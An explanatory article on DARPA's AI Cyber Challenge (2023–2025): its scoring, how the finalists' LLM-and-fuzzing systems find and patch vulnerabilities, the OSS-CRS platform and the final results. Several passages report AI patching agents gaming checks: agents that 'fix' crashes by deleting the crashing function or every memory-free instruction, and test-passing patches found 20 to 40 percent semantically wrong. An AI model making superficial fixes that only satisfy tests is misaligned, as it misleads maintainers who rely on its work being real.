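# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC): AI systems that find and fix software vulnerabilities

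## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and how could a team win?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build systems that find security flaws in software and repair them without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research, joined in March 2024. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. The finalists' systems combined older methods of testing programs with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

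### Open-source code and the search for flaws

Banks, power companies, water utilities and hospitals all depend on open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Most of the code that needs protection is open source, and volunteers often write it, according to DARPA's contest page, *AI Cyber Challenge*. The teams behind widely used libraries are often small and short of resources, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. The organisations that run the code may be short of resources too. Axios reported in *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI cybersecurity tools* (2023) that much public infrastructure lacks money and technical staff. Hospitals were a particular worry, and ARPA-H reported in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* that ransomware attacks on US health care had grown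 300 percent in a decade. Attacks forced hospitals to divert patients to neighbouring hospitals, and some hospitals closed permanently.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. A common vulnerability in programs written in C is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves room for, say, 64 characters, copies in the input without checking its length, and overwrites neighbouring memory when the input is longer.

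The standard automatic way to hunt for such flaws is fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. Large programs rarely have one obvious place to put test data, so developers write a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the larger one, such as the code that reads image files. They also build a test version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports certain errors as they happen. Without it, the program can keep running with no visible error after an overflow corrupts memory. An input that reproducibly triggers the flaw is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects in this way. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), says the service has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016.

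When fuzzing makes a program crash, someone still has to work out why and write a patch, a change to the source code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) finds, confirms and repairs vulnerabilities without human intervention.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014–2016

DARPA had held an earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines attacked and defended small programs on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. The machines worked on binaries, which are programs compiled into machine code, without the source code. Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the final in August 2016. The blogger fuzyll found in *the only winning move* (2016) that Mayhem won even though it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data.

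AIxCC was very different. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final written with access to the organisers' database, singles out two differences: AIxCC used real open-source projects in C and Java, and it supplied the teams with LLMs, which the earlier competitors did not have. The systems also did not attack each other. Each worked alone on tasks from the organisers and had to make a program fail in a test harness, which is much easier than breaking into a running computer.

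### Prizes, partners and changes of plan

The White House announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) describes a plan for three rounds. A qualifying round in spring 2024 would send up to 20 teams to a semifinal at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows Black Hat each August. Up to five of them would go on to the final a year later.

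DARPA changed this in December 2023, before any team had competed. It merged the qualifying round into the semifinal and raised the number of finalists to seven, as DARPA explained in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). The prize money went from $18.5 million to $29.5 million:

| Prizes | Plan of August 2023 | Plan of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | none | 7 × $1 million = $7 million |
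| Semifinal | 5 × $2 million = $10 million | 7 × $2 million = $14 million |
| Final | $8.5 million | $4 million + $3 million + $1.5 million = $8.5 million |
| Total | $18.5 million | $29.5 million |

Only $4 million of the increase was new money. At the launch, DARPA had already set aside $7 million in research funding to help small firms compete, and in December it turned that sum into prizes. Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund gives the total as $30.5 million in *Hack to the Future*, but DARPA's own figure stayed at $29.5 million. The winning small businesses each received $1 million for a concept paper of at most 20 pages, months before any system ran. The judges chose fairly well, since four of the seven winners listed on DARPA's contest website (Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug) later reached the final.

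ARPA-H contributed $20 million and expertise in health care. DARPA (2024) said the money would reward top performers and help move the technology into medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment. The advertised prize total did not change when ARPA-H joined, so part of the $20 million presumably went towards prizes that DARPA had already promised.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave teams technical support and access to their models. For the semifinal, each company provided $5,000 in credits per team, and Microsoft provided credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams. Each finalist therefore had $150,000 of donated model use to develop its system, plus $100,000 in Azure computing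 from DARPA. Microsoft contributed expert advice to the final, as did the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF had joined as challenge adviser at the launch, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023). It helped make the challenges realistic and was to help bring the results into use.

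Those credits did not add to what a system could spend during the scored round. The organisers supplied the accounts for that round and gave each team a separate budget of $85,000 for Azure computing and $50,000 for model use. If a system overspent on either, nothing it submitted afterwards scored.

Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), the prizes came with an obligation for finalists to publish both their semifinal and final systems under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks of the final. Intellectual property from before the contest was exempt. Commercial products that a system relied on were also exempt, so a published system might still need a paid LLM to run.

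### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA received nearly 40 working systems and ran each on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. The organisers had added flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, to this software for the contest. Each project came as a large initial block of code followed by a series of smaller changes, called commits, with at most one added flaw in each. To score, a system had to trigger a flaw and identify the commit that introduced it, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024).

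DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of the synthetic flaws and patched 15 of them (11 in C code and four in Java). They also found one real bug, in SQLite3. DARPA later said the systems had found 37 percent of the synthetic flaws, which implies a total of about 59, and patched 25 percent. These figures combine the results of all the systems, so each system may have found and patched far fewer. The top seven teams each won $2 million: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, Shellphish, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain.

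Zhang and colleagues identify two faults in the semifinal's design that the organisers then corrected. The first was that a patch earned points only if the team also submitted its own PoV, a rule already present in the draft format that Trail of Bits discussed in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024). A system that was good at repair but poor at discovery could therefore earn few points for its patches. In the final, a team could submit a patch without a PoV, and the organisers tested it against all teams' PoVs.

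The other fault was that each project took a lot of engineering to prepare. The semifinal used a custom layout, modelled on OSS-Fuzz but different enough that DARPA warned teams not to assume the two matched. For the final, the organisers adopted the OSS-Fuzz format itself, which was also useful beyond the contest because hundreds of real projects already used it.

### Tasks in the final

The finalists had three unscored practice rounds before the one that counted. Kim and colleagues list the conditions of each:

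| Round | Opening date, 2025 | Model budget | Computing budget | Tasks | Time per delta scan | Time per full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 1 | 1 April | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 | 48 hours | none set |
| Practice 2 | 6 May | $10,000 | $20,000 | 15 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Practice 3 | 5 June | $30,000 | $50,000 | 30 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Scored final | 26 June | $50,000 | $85,000 | 53 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

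The figure of 53 comes from Zhang and colleagues; Kim and colleagues count 55. The scored round ran for about 143 hours, with up to eight tasks open at once. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August.

The semifinal had offered only one type of challenge, as Trail of Bits noted in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). For the final, the organisers used more than one type to try to imitate everyday work on a software project. In a full scan, a system searched an entire codebase, as a developer might before a new release. In a delta scan, it received a codebase and a set of changes, and had to find flaws that the changes introduced or exposed. A flaw in old code counted if a change made it reachable, for example by switching on a setting.

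Some tasks also came with a SARIF report, a warning from a code-analysis tool in a standard format, and the system had to judge whether the warning was correct. Finally, a system could submit a bundle, which linked the PoV, patch and SARIF report for one flaw. Maintainers have to do this sort of matching by hand when reports about the same bug arrive separately.

Of the 53 tasks, 48 were scored. These were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans, drawn from 24 projects. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities and sent out 13 SARIF reports, five of them false. They took inspiration from old, publicly known bugs but wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Eight tasks had no planted vulnerabilities and were included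 only for finding zero-days, which scored like any other vulnerability.

For scoring, a vulnerability was a crash that a system could trigger through one of the supplied harnesses. This definition made judging objective, but it differs from what security engineers mean by the word. It can miss a password check that lets everyone in, because that flaw may never cause a crash, and it includes many crashes that are of no use to an attacker.

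Once the round opened, the teams lost access to their own machines. On the internet, the systems could reach only the contest server, the approved LLMs and whatever they needed to build the software. DARPA allowed custom models, which it had barred from the semifinal, if the team published them. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also lists grounds for disqualification, such as comparing the contest code with the public original to spot the organisers' edits, or "fixing" a program that frees the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

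### How the points added up

Every PoV, patch and SARIF judgement lost value as its deadline approached. The organisers multiplied its full value by a time factor:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A submission kept all of its value if made immediately, 75 percent if made halfway through the time allowed, and half if made at the last second. For a SARIF judgement, timing started when the report arrived.

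| Submission | Formula | Range in points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2τ | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 6τ | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF judgement | 1τ | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | half the value of its PoV and patch together, plus up to 3 for linking a SARIF report | −7 to 7 |

The last range comes from Zhang and colleagues, but the worst-case loss under DARPA's formula is smaller. A wrong bundle subtracts its own value from the score, but the SARIF bonus drops to zero in any bundle with a wrong link, so the loss is at most half of 2 + 6, or 4 points.

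DARPA (2025) deliberately made patches worth three times as much as PoVs and advertised this weighting when it published the first version of the guide. Bundles further reduced the share of points that came from finding flaws. A system that found a flaw immediately, patched it and correctly linked the PoV to the patch earned 2 points for the PoV, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle, or 12 in total. If there was also a SARIF report to judge and link, the maximum was 16.

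A patch had to apply cleanly, build, pass the project's functional tests and stop every known PoV for that flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. For example, a patch that blocked only one input that overflowed a buffer would score nothing if a rival had triggered the same overflow with a different input. The more PoVs the teams and organisers found for a flaw, the harder it was for a superficial fix to pass, but a patch could stop every known crash and still be wrong in a way the tests missed.

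The remaining element was accuracy. For each task the organisers computed r, the share of a system's counted submissions that were correct, and multiplied the task's whole score by

1 − (1 − r)^4

PoVs that did not reproduce counted against r, as did patches that failed to build or to fix anything, redundant patches, false or withdrawn SARIF judgements, and wrong or duplicate bundles. Repeated PoVs for the same flaw did not reduce accuracy, but only the last one scored, and it was worth less because it came later. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not reduce accuracy either, because developers routinely revise a fix after seeing test results.

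Take a full scan in which a system finds six flaws. Halfway through the time limit it submits a correct PoV, patch and bundle for each. Every flaw is worth 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9 points, so the task is worth 54 before the multiplier, from 18 correct submissions. Now add some patches that fix nothing:

| r | Correct | Wrong | Multiplier | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 0.9999 | 53.99 |
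| 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 0.9375 | 50.63 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 27 | 0.8704 | 47.00 |

The formula heavily penalizes only very inaccurate systems, although Kim and colleagues write that false submissions "significantly degrade the overall score". With 27 useless patches and 18 good submissions, the system in the example still keeps 87 percent of its points. It would lose 41 percent if it submitted 72 useless patches (r = 0.2). At r = 0.4, one more speculative patch loses about 0.4 points if it fails and gains about 4.6 if it succeeds, so a team could expect to gain points by submitting a patch with only a one-in-ten chance of success. A volunteer maintainer who had to read 27 bad patches would probably want a heavier penalty.

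The multiplier applied to each task separately, so a team's bad submissions on one task did not affect its scores on the other 47. A team's total was the sum of its task scores. Six points for a patch to a small image library counted the same as six points for a patch to Wireshark. This favoured a system that could keep working through unfamiliar projects, eight at a time, for six days with nobody to restart it.

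## How do the finalists' systems find and repair flaws, and can others run them?

All seven finalists combined fuzzing with language models, but they relied on the models to very different degrees. Most of this table draws on Zhang and colleagues, who read the code of all seven systems and questioned every team.

| Team | Who they are | System | Main design idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST, POSTECH | Atlantis | Run many independent methods side by side |
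| Trail of Bits | Security company | Buttercup | Fix the steps in advance and use models only where ordinary tools fall short |
| Theori | Security company | RoboDuck | Let AI agents lead, working from a list of suspected bugs |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Texas A&M, City University of Hong Kong, Imperial College London | FuzzingBrain | Run 23 simple strategies in parallel |
| Shellphish | University researchers | Artiphishell | Cover the widest range of techniques, with 53 components |
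| 42-b3yond-6ug | University researchers | BugBuster | Rely on traditional fuzzing, with models in a supporting role |
| Lacrosse | Researchers at the company SIFT | Lacrosse | Have a central scheduler hand tasks to fuzzers and several models |

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, and reads the result before choosing its next step.

### From source code to a confirmed flaw

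Suppose a change to an image library introduces a buffer overflow because a new function uses a length from the image file without checking it. A system that receives this change as a delta scan first builds the library with its harnesses and sanitizers, which can be a lot of work. For example, the Dropbear project has 17 harnesses, and building each one with three sanitizers produces 51 programs to fuzz (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*).

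The fuzzers start from sample inputs, called seeds, alter them at random and keep any altered versions that reach new parts of the code. Randomly altered inputs rarely pass the checks of a strict file format, so six of the seven systems have language models write seeds. The model reads the harness, works out what kind of input it takes and usually writes a Python script that generates the seeds. A script can calculate values such as checksums, which a model would probably get wrong if it wrote the bytes itself. Four systems also use a model to help when the fuzzers get stuck at a particular point in the code.

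Five systems have a model look for the flaw directly. Most start by picking out suspicious code, using both the model and tools that analyse code without running it. This produces false alarms, which the teams filter in different ways. RoboDuck measures confidence using the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, which takes little compute, and Artiphishell takes a weighted vote among several tools and models.

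An agent then writes an input intended to trigger the suspected flaw, runs it and uses the result to guide the next attempt. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split this job between two agents, one to reach the suspicious code and one to make it fail. FuzzingBrain's simplest strategy gives a model the code change and the harness. The model proposes an input, then receives the program's output and a record of which code ran. After five failed attempts, the system switches to another model.

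The two searches also help each other. Five systems pass model-written inputs to the fuzzers even when those inputs fail to cause a crash, because a small random change to a near miss may be enough to cause one. FuzzingBrain stores these inputs in a shared folder and deletes them after 10 minutes to keep the folder from overflowing. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also give their models data on which code the fuzzers have reached.

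When an input crashes the program, the system checks that it can reproduce the crash. In a delta scan, Atlantis also runs the input on the old version of the code, because crashes that also occurred there did not score. The system then removes duplicates, since fuzzers may hit the same overflow hundreds of times. It usually does this by comparing stack traces, which list the function calls that led to each crash. This method is imperfect because one flaw can cause crashes in several places and two flaws can cause crashes in the same function. FuzzingBrain shows doubtful pairs to three language models and treats a pair as duplicates if two of the models agree. All seven systems submit a new PoV as soon as they have one.

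### From a confirmed flaw to a patch

The sanitizer reports where the program wrote outside its memory, but the mistake may be elsewhere in the code. In the image library, the crash happens where the program copies the data, but the missing check may belong in the code that reads the length. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell therefore have a separate step to find the root cause. Buttercup looks at up to 15 inputs that trigger the same flaw, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

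All seven systems then follow much the same loop. A model searches the code and writes a patch, and the system rebuilds the program and replays the PoV. Every system except BugBuster also runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt. Rebuilding a large project every time is slow, so Atlantis and Artiphishell reuse earlier build results. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching system, reports that this reuse cut build times for C projects by 55 percent on average.

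Patches can also reveal duplicate PoVs that stack traces miss. Atlantis tests each new PoV against its existing patches and writes a new patch only if none of them stops the crash. Systems from four teams (Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug) calculate a minimal set of patches that covers every known PoV. Artiphishell waits at least an hour before submitting its chosen patches, in case more PoVs turn up, and loses some of the points awarded for speed.

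Bundling a PoV with its patch takes little extra work because the system used that PoV to write the patch. Assessing SARIF reports is harder. Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain look for a PoV that matches the warning. They submit only "correct" verdicts, since failing to find a crash does not prove that a warning is false. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse use a language model to reach a verdict, so they can also reject false warnings but have less evidence for their answers. RoboDuck initially rejects any warning that matches nothing on its list of suspected bugs, and changes its answer if new evidence appears.

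### Where the designs differ

Team Atlanta designed Atlantis on the assumption that parts of it would fail. It has one bug-finding subsystem for C, one for Java and one for both languages, so two subsystems work on every task. Each task gets its own machines, so a failure in one task should not affect the others. Kim and colleagues planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each full scan and 3,000 for each delta scan, which had half the time.

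Team Atlanta first tried to build a single agent that could patch everything, but it became more complex and brittle as the team extended it to more kinds of bug, according to the team's paper *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*. In the final, the team's system, Atlantis, used eight patching agents, six built by the team and two existing open-source ones. Four groups of agents work in parallel. Within each group, the agents take turns until one produces a patch that passes the checks, and Atlantis takes the first such patch from any group. This favours agents that are fast but careless, such as one that "fixes" a crash by deleting the function where it happens, so the team put its more reliable agents first in each group.

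Kim, Min and colleagues tested five of the agents separately on 92 flaws from the contest, running each agent five times:

| Patching method | Flaws patched, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| Weakest single agent, best of five runs | 72 |
| Strongest single agents, best of five runs | 84 |
| All five agents, best of all runs | 87 |
| Atlantis's complete patching system | 84 |

A patch counted if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, even if it wasn't correct. By this measure, a variety of agents patched only three more flaws than the strongest agents could with repeated attempts. The first agent in the queue also produced 91 percent of the complete system's successful patches. Reliability is probably a better reason to use several agents, since the complete system had no errors that stopped it from working on a flaw.

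Trail of Bits rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch for the final, according to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. Its engineers set the order of the steps and divided patching among four agents: one finds the root cause, one chooses a strategy, one writes the patch and one learns from failures. They believed well-defined tasks did not need the most powerful models. Using cheaper models, Buttercup took in about three times as much text as Atlantis in the final, for about $8,000 less. A fixed workflow is also easier to test, but it may work poorly on bugs its designers did not expect.

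RoboDuck gives its agents much more freedom to decide what to read and which tools to use. The agent that writes patches can also query a second agent about the code. RoboDuck relies on its list of suspected bugs to write PoVs and patches, judge SARIF reports and assemble bundles.

FuzzingBrain came from one of the smallest teams, and AI wrote over 90 percent of its code. Of its 23 strategies, 10 produce PoVs and 13 produce patches. Each is a separate Python script, and the differences between them can be small. For example, one strategy asks a model which functions to repair, another selects every function that the code change touched, and a third combines the two lists. The system ran on about 100 rented virtual machines.

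Artiphishell has models add notes to the source code that mark which internal states of the program are worth exploring by the fuzzer. BugBuster has only one patching agent but runs it in 16 configurations. Lacrosse starts with cheap models and moves to expensive ones if the cheap ones fail.

It is hard to say which of these approaches works best. Zhang and colleagues did not test the techniques separately, because that would have meant moving them all onto one platform. Kim, Min and colleagues ran the patching parts of two rival systems on their 92 flaws. Buttercup patched 57 and RoboDuck 16. But RoboDuck's result probably doesn't reflect what it can do, because the patching parts had to be separated from the systems they were built for, and RoboDuck earned slightly more points for patches than Buttercup in the final. The choice of approach may matter less in future, since Zhang and colleagues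 expect stronger models to allow simpler designs.

### Choosing among patches, and patching without a PoV

Team Atlanta points out that a system cannot choose a patch by taking the most common answer from several models, as it can for a factual question, because two correct patches may look completely different. The system can instead test a patch directly by replaying the PoV. If the program still crashes, the patch is wrong.

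A superficial fix may pass a test with only one PoV, so Atlantis and FuzzingBrain use one PoV while writing a patch, then test the patch against more before submitting it. Artiphishell also fuzzes the patched program for five minutes to look for new crashes. Three systems add a language model to judge at least some patches.

A patch can pass all these checks and still be semantically incorrect, meaning it does not properly fix the flaw or it changes what the program should do. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers from Team Atlanta later reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were semantically incorrect. Choosing among patches from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system, but people still needed to review the patches.

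Three systems (RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse) sometimes submitted patches for flaws they had not triggered. The rules allowed this, and some flaws are easy to spot in the code but hard to trigger. For example, a model might detect the missing length check in the image library but fail to construct a file that reaches it. The suspected flaw might not exist, or the patch might not fix it, and either mistake reduced the team's accuracy on that task.

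The teams limited this risk mainly by waiting, which gave their systems more time to find a PoV. Waiting also reduced the value of the patch, as these figures for a six-hour delta scan show:

| System | Earliest submission without a PoV | Most a correct patch could earn, out of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | After 45 minutes | 5.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | Halfway through | 4.5 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.25 |

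RoboDuck also required a good record with patches based on PoVs. FuzzingBrain submitted at most three patches without a PoV per task. In full scans, it had a model rate functions from 1 to 10 for signs of a flaw and considered only those that scored at least 7. It then fuzzed the patched program for 60 seconds, according to Sheng and colleagues (Zhang and colleagues give 25 seconds), and rejected the patch if the program crashed. This test is weak because the fuzzers had usually been running for hours without triggering the flaw, so another minute without a crash is little evidence that the patch removed it.

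Team Atlanta wanted its patches to be precise, so its system, Atlantis, submitted only patches it could test with a PoV.

### What stood in the way of reuse

All seven teams published their systems, and the contest's official archive links to them, the challenges and the organisers' software. But few people outside the teams could use the systems. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven in March 2026 and found three main obstacles. Most of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta and were presenting their own solution, but their account of Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, is unflattering.

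One obstacle was that every team had written its own software for tracking model spending, choosing between models and testing patches. When an AI company changes how programs connect to its models, someone has to update each system separately.

Another obstacle to running the systems was their dependence on the contest's cloud environment, which has since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage on Microsoft's Azure, and it requested more machines directly from Azure as needed.

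The systems' components were hard to separate. For example, a researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzer with Buttercup's patching agents would have had to rebuild one system inside the other.

Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain have standalone versions that run on a single machine instead of in the cloud, and Shellphish published a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Running a system can still be expensive, since one with no spending limit can use more than $1,000 an hour. Maintenance is also a problem. By May 2026 the teams had archived two of the seven released systems and three more showed no activity, according to a talk by Chin (2026), in *OSS-CRS*.

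### OSS-CRS

OSS-CRS is a platform for running and combining cyber reasoning systems, including on a laptop. The user chooses a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and the processor cores, memory and model budget for each. The platform then works in three stages:

1. It prepares the chosen systems, which can then be used on any compatible project.
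2. It compiles the project.
3. It runs the systems until the user stops them or time runs out.

All requests to language models go through a single gateway, which blocks a system's requests once it has spent its budget. The systems exchange work only through the platform. Each puts its seeds, PoVs and patches in a folder, and the platform removes identical copies and shares the rest. One team's fuzzer can therefore find a crash that another team's agent repairs, and if one system fails, the others can continue. The platform also checks patches. It starts from a saved copy of the compiled project, applies the patch, rebuilds only what has changed, replays the PoV and runs the tests.

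To test this, Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis's three bug-finding subsystems to the platform. This took about one working day for the Java subsystem, three for the one that handles both Java and C, and more than four for the C subsystem. Someone unfamiliar with Atlantis would probably need longer. They left some parts out, including a component that calculates which input would send a program down a particular path. That component had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the contest.

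They then ran the reduced Atlantis on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Each project got up to 24 hours on half of a 32-core machine and up to $50 of model use. In March they reported 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one, and had not yet responded to the other six. In the abstract of a version presented in August, Chin and colleagues give lower figures of seven bugs in six projects, with one of high severity, without explaining the change. Maintainers may have rejected some of the reports. Either way, the test shows that much of Atlantis can find bugs without the contest's cloud.

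OSS-CRS still requires a project to have an OSS-Fuzz build script and at least one harness. More than 1,000 projects already do. For any other project, someone has to write them first.

OpenSSF, which had advised on the contest, took over hosting the platform in April 2026 and later accepted it as a sandbox project, its category for early-stage work. Woeste reports that OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool from the contest. In May, OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* listed Buttercup's patching component as planned and general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as available. By August, Chin and colleagues had moved components from every finalist's system to the platform. Researchers can compare any of these components on the project's benchmark, CRSBench, which is based on problems from the contest and Team Atlanta's own tests.

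## What did the final show, and why did Team Atlanta win?

According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities in the 143-hour final (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, mainly because its system kept working throughout while several rival systems broke down.

### The corrected totals

Many accounts of the final give lower success rates of 77 and 61 percent. Andrew Carney, DARPA's programme manager, used these figures at the awards ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), based on a total of 70 synthetic flaws. The contest's administrator later found that there were only 63, and DARPA corrected its announcement. Axios had already reported the old percentages, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated them months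 later. DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly describes 68 percent as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, when it is the share of all 63.

These totals combine all seven systems. Kim and colleagues report that the best system, Atlantis, correctly patched 31 of 43 flaws. The final's discovery rate was well above the semifinal's 37 percent, although the tasks, budgets and language models had changed.

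The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted, but sources differ on how many. On the day of the awards, DARPA announced 18 flaws (six in C code and 12 in Java) and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 flaws in ten projects (10 in C and 15 in Java), 12 of which the teams had patched. Woeste gives 27, the number of issues that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced before reporting them to maintainers.

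None of these sources explains the difference. The most likely reason is timing, since Carney marked the first count as incomplete and Ada Logics then went through several rounds of testing. Reviewers may also have disagreed about when similar crashes count as separate flaws. For example, the list of 25 includes three integer overflows in one small program, shadowsocks-libev. Most of the Java flaws on the list make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash it but does not normally let an attacker take control.

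### Where the points came from

Zhang and colleagues break down the scores as follows. The last column shows what each team lost for inaccurate submissions, and the other columns already reflect that loss.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total | Lost to penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
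| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

Team Atlanta's lead came mostly from fixing flaws. For finding them, it earned only 9.5 points more than 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished sixth after losing most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. A good patch also earned points in two ways, because it raised the value of the bundle that contained it. Of the 99 bundles the teams submitted, 91 were correct. Seven of the other eight failed because of a bad patch, and one linked the wrong items.

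### Why the rivals fell behind

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and Atlantis scored in every one. Trail of Bits' Buttercup was competitive until the third phase and Theori's RoboDuck until the fourth, but both gained little after that. Lacrosse did almost nothing after the early phases.

A Wireshark task in the third phase probably caused the trouble for Buttercup and RoboDuck. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, and its compiled files needed about 1 TB of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. This is a hypothesis, because the teams sent the organisers only some of their systems' activity records. RoboDuck may have had another problem, since it was still reporting work on first-phase tasks during the third phase. Lacrosse's failure is better understood. The machine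 that assigned its work ran out of memory, and the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw.

Atlantis had failures too. It produced nothing for the tasks based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, although it kept signalling that it was running. Team Atlanta found another problem hours before the deadline. To keep Atlantis from patching the test harnesses, the team had told it to skip any file with "fuzz" in its path, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names used for a trial run. With such names, Atlantis would have patched nothing. The team fixed this in time, and later learned that no project in the final had such a name.

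Team Atlanta also spent far more than most of its rivals, about $103,300 against $39,600 for Trail of Bits. All the teams had the same budget, and a system that has crashed stops spending, so the difference partly reflects reliability. But Atlantis may also have done better because it ran more machines. High spending was not enough by itself, since Fuzzing Brain spent $75,400 and finished fourth.

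Accuracy penalties moved Theori from about 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits to 8.7 points behind, which dropped it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million in prize money. The final gap was smaller than the 12 points a team could earn by immediately finding, patching and bundling one flaw.

Leaving out duplicates, only 20 of Theori's 63 patches and 14 of Fuzzing Brain's 60 were correct. Most of the bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems wrote many patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Theori's riskier approach had some benefit, since RoboDuck produced three correct patches for flaws it had not triggered, according to Team Atlanta.

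### What simpler tools could do

Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same 63 flaws to see how much the finalists' elaborate designs had added. They searched for the flaws with ordinary fuzzers, run in parallel without a language model. To repair the flaws, they used both Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and a minimal patching agent taken from Atlantis. They checked the patches by hand.

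Fuzzing found 34 of the flaws. The minimal agent properly fixed 31, and Claude Code fixed 33. Combining these results with those of the final gives the following breakdown:

| | Finalists only | Both | Simpler tools only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 | 32 | 2 | 7 |
| Properly fixed | 16 | 27 | 9 | 11 |

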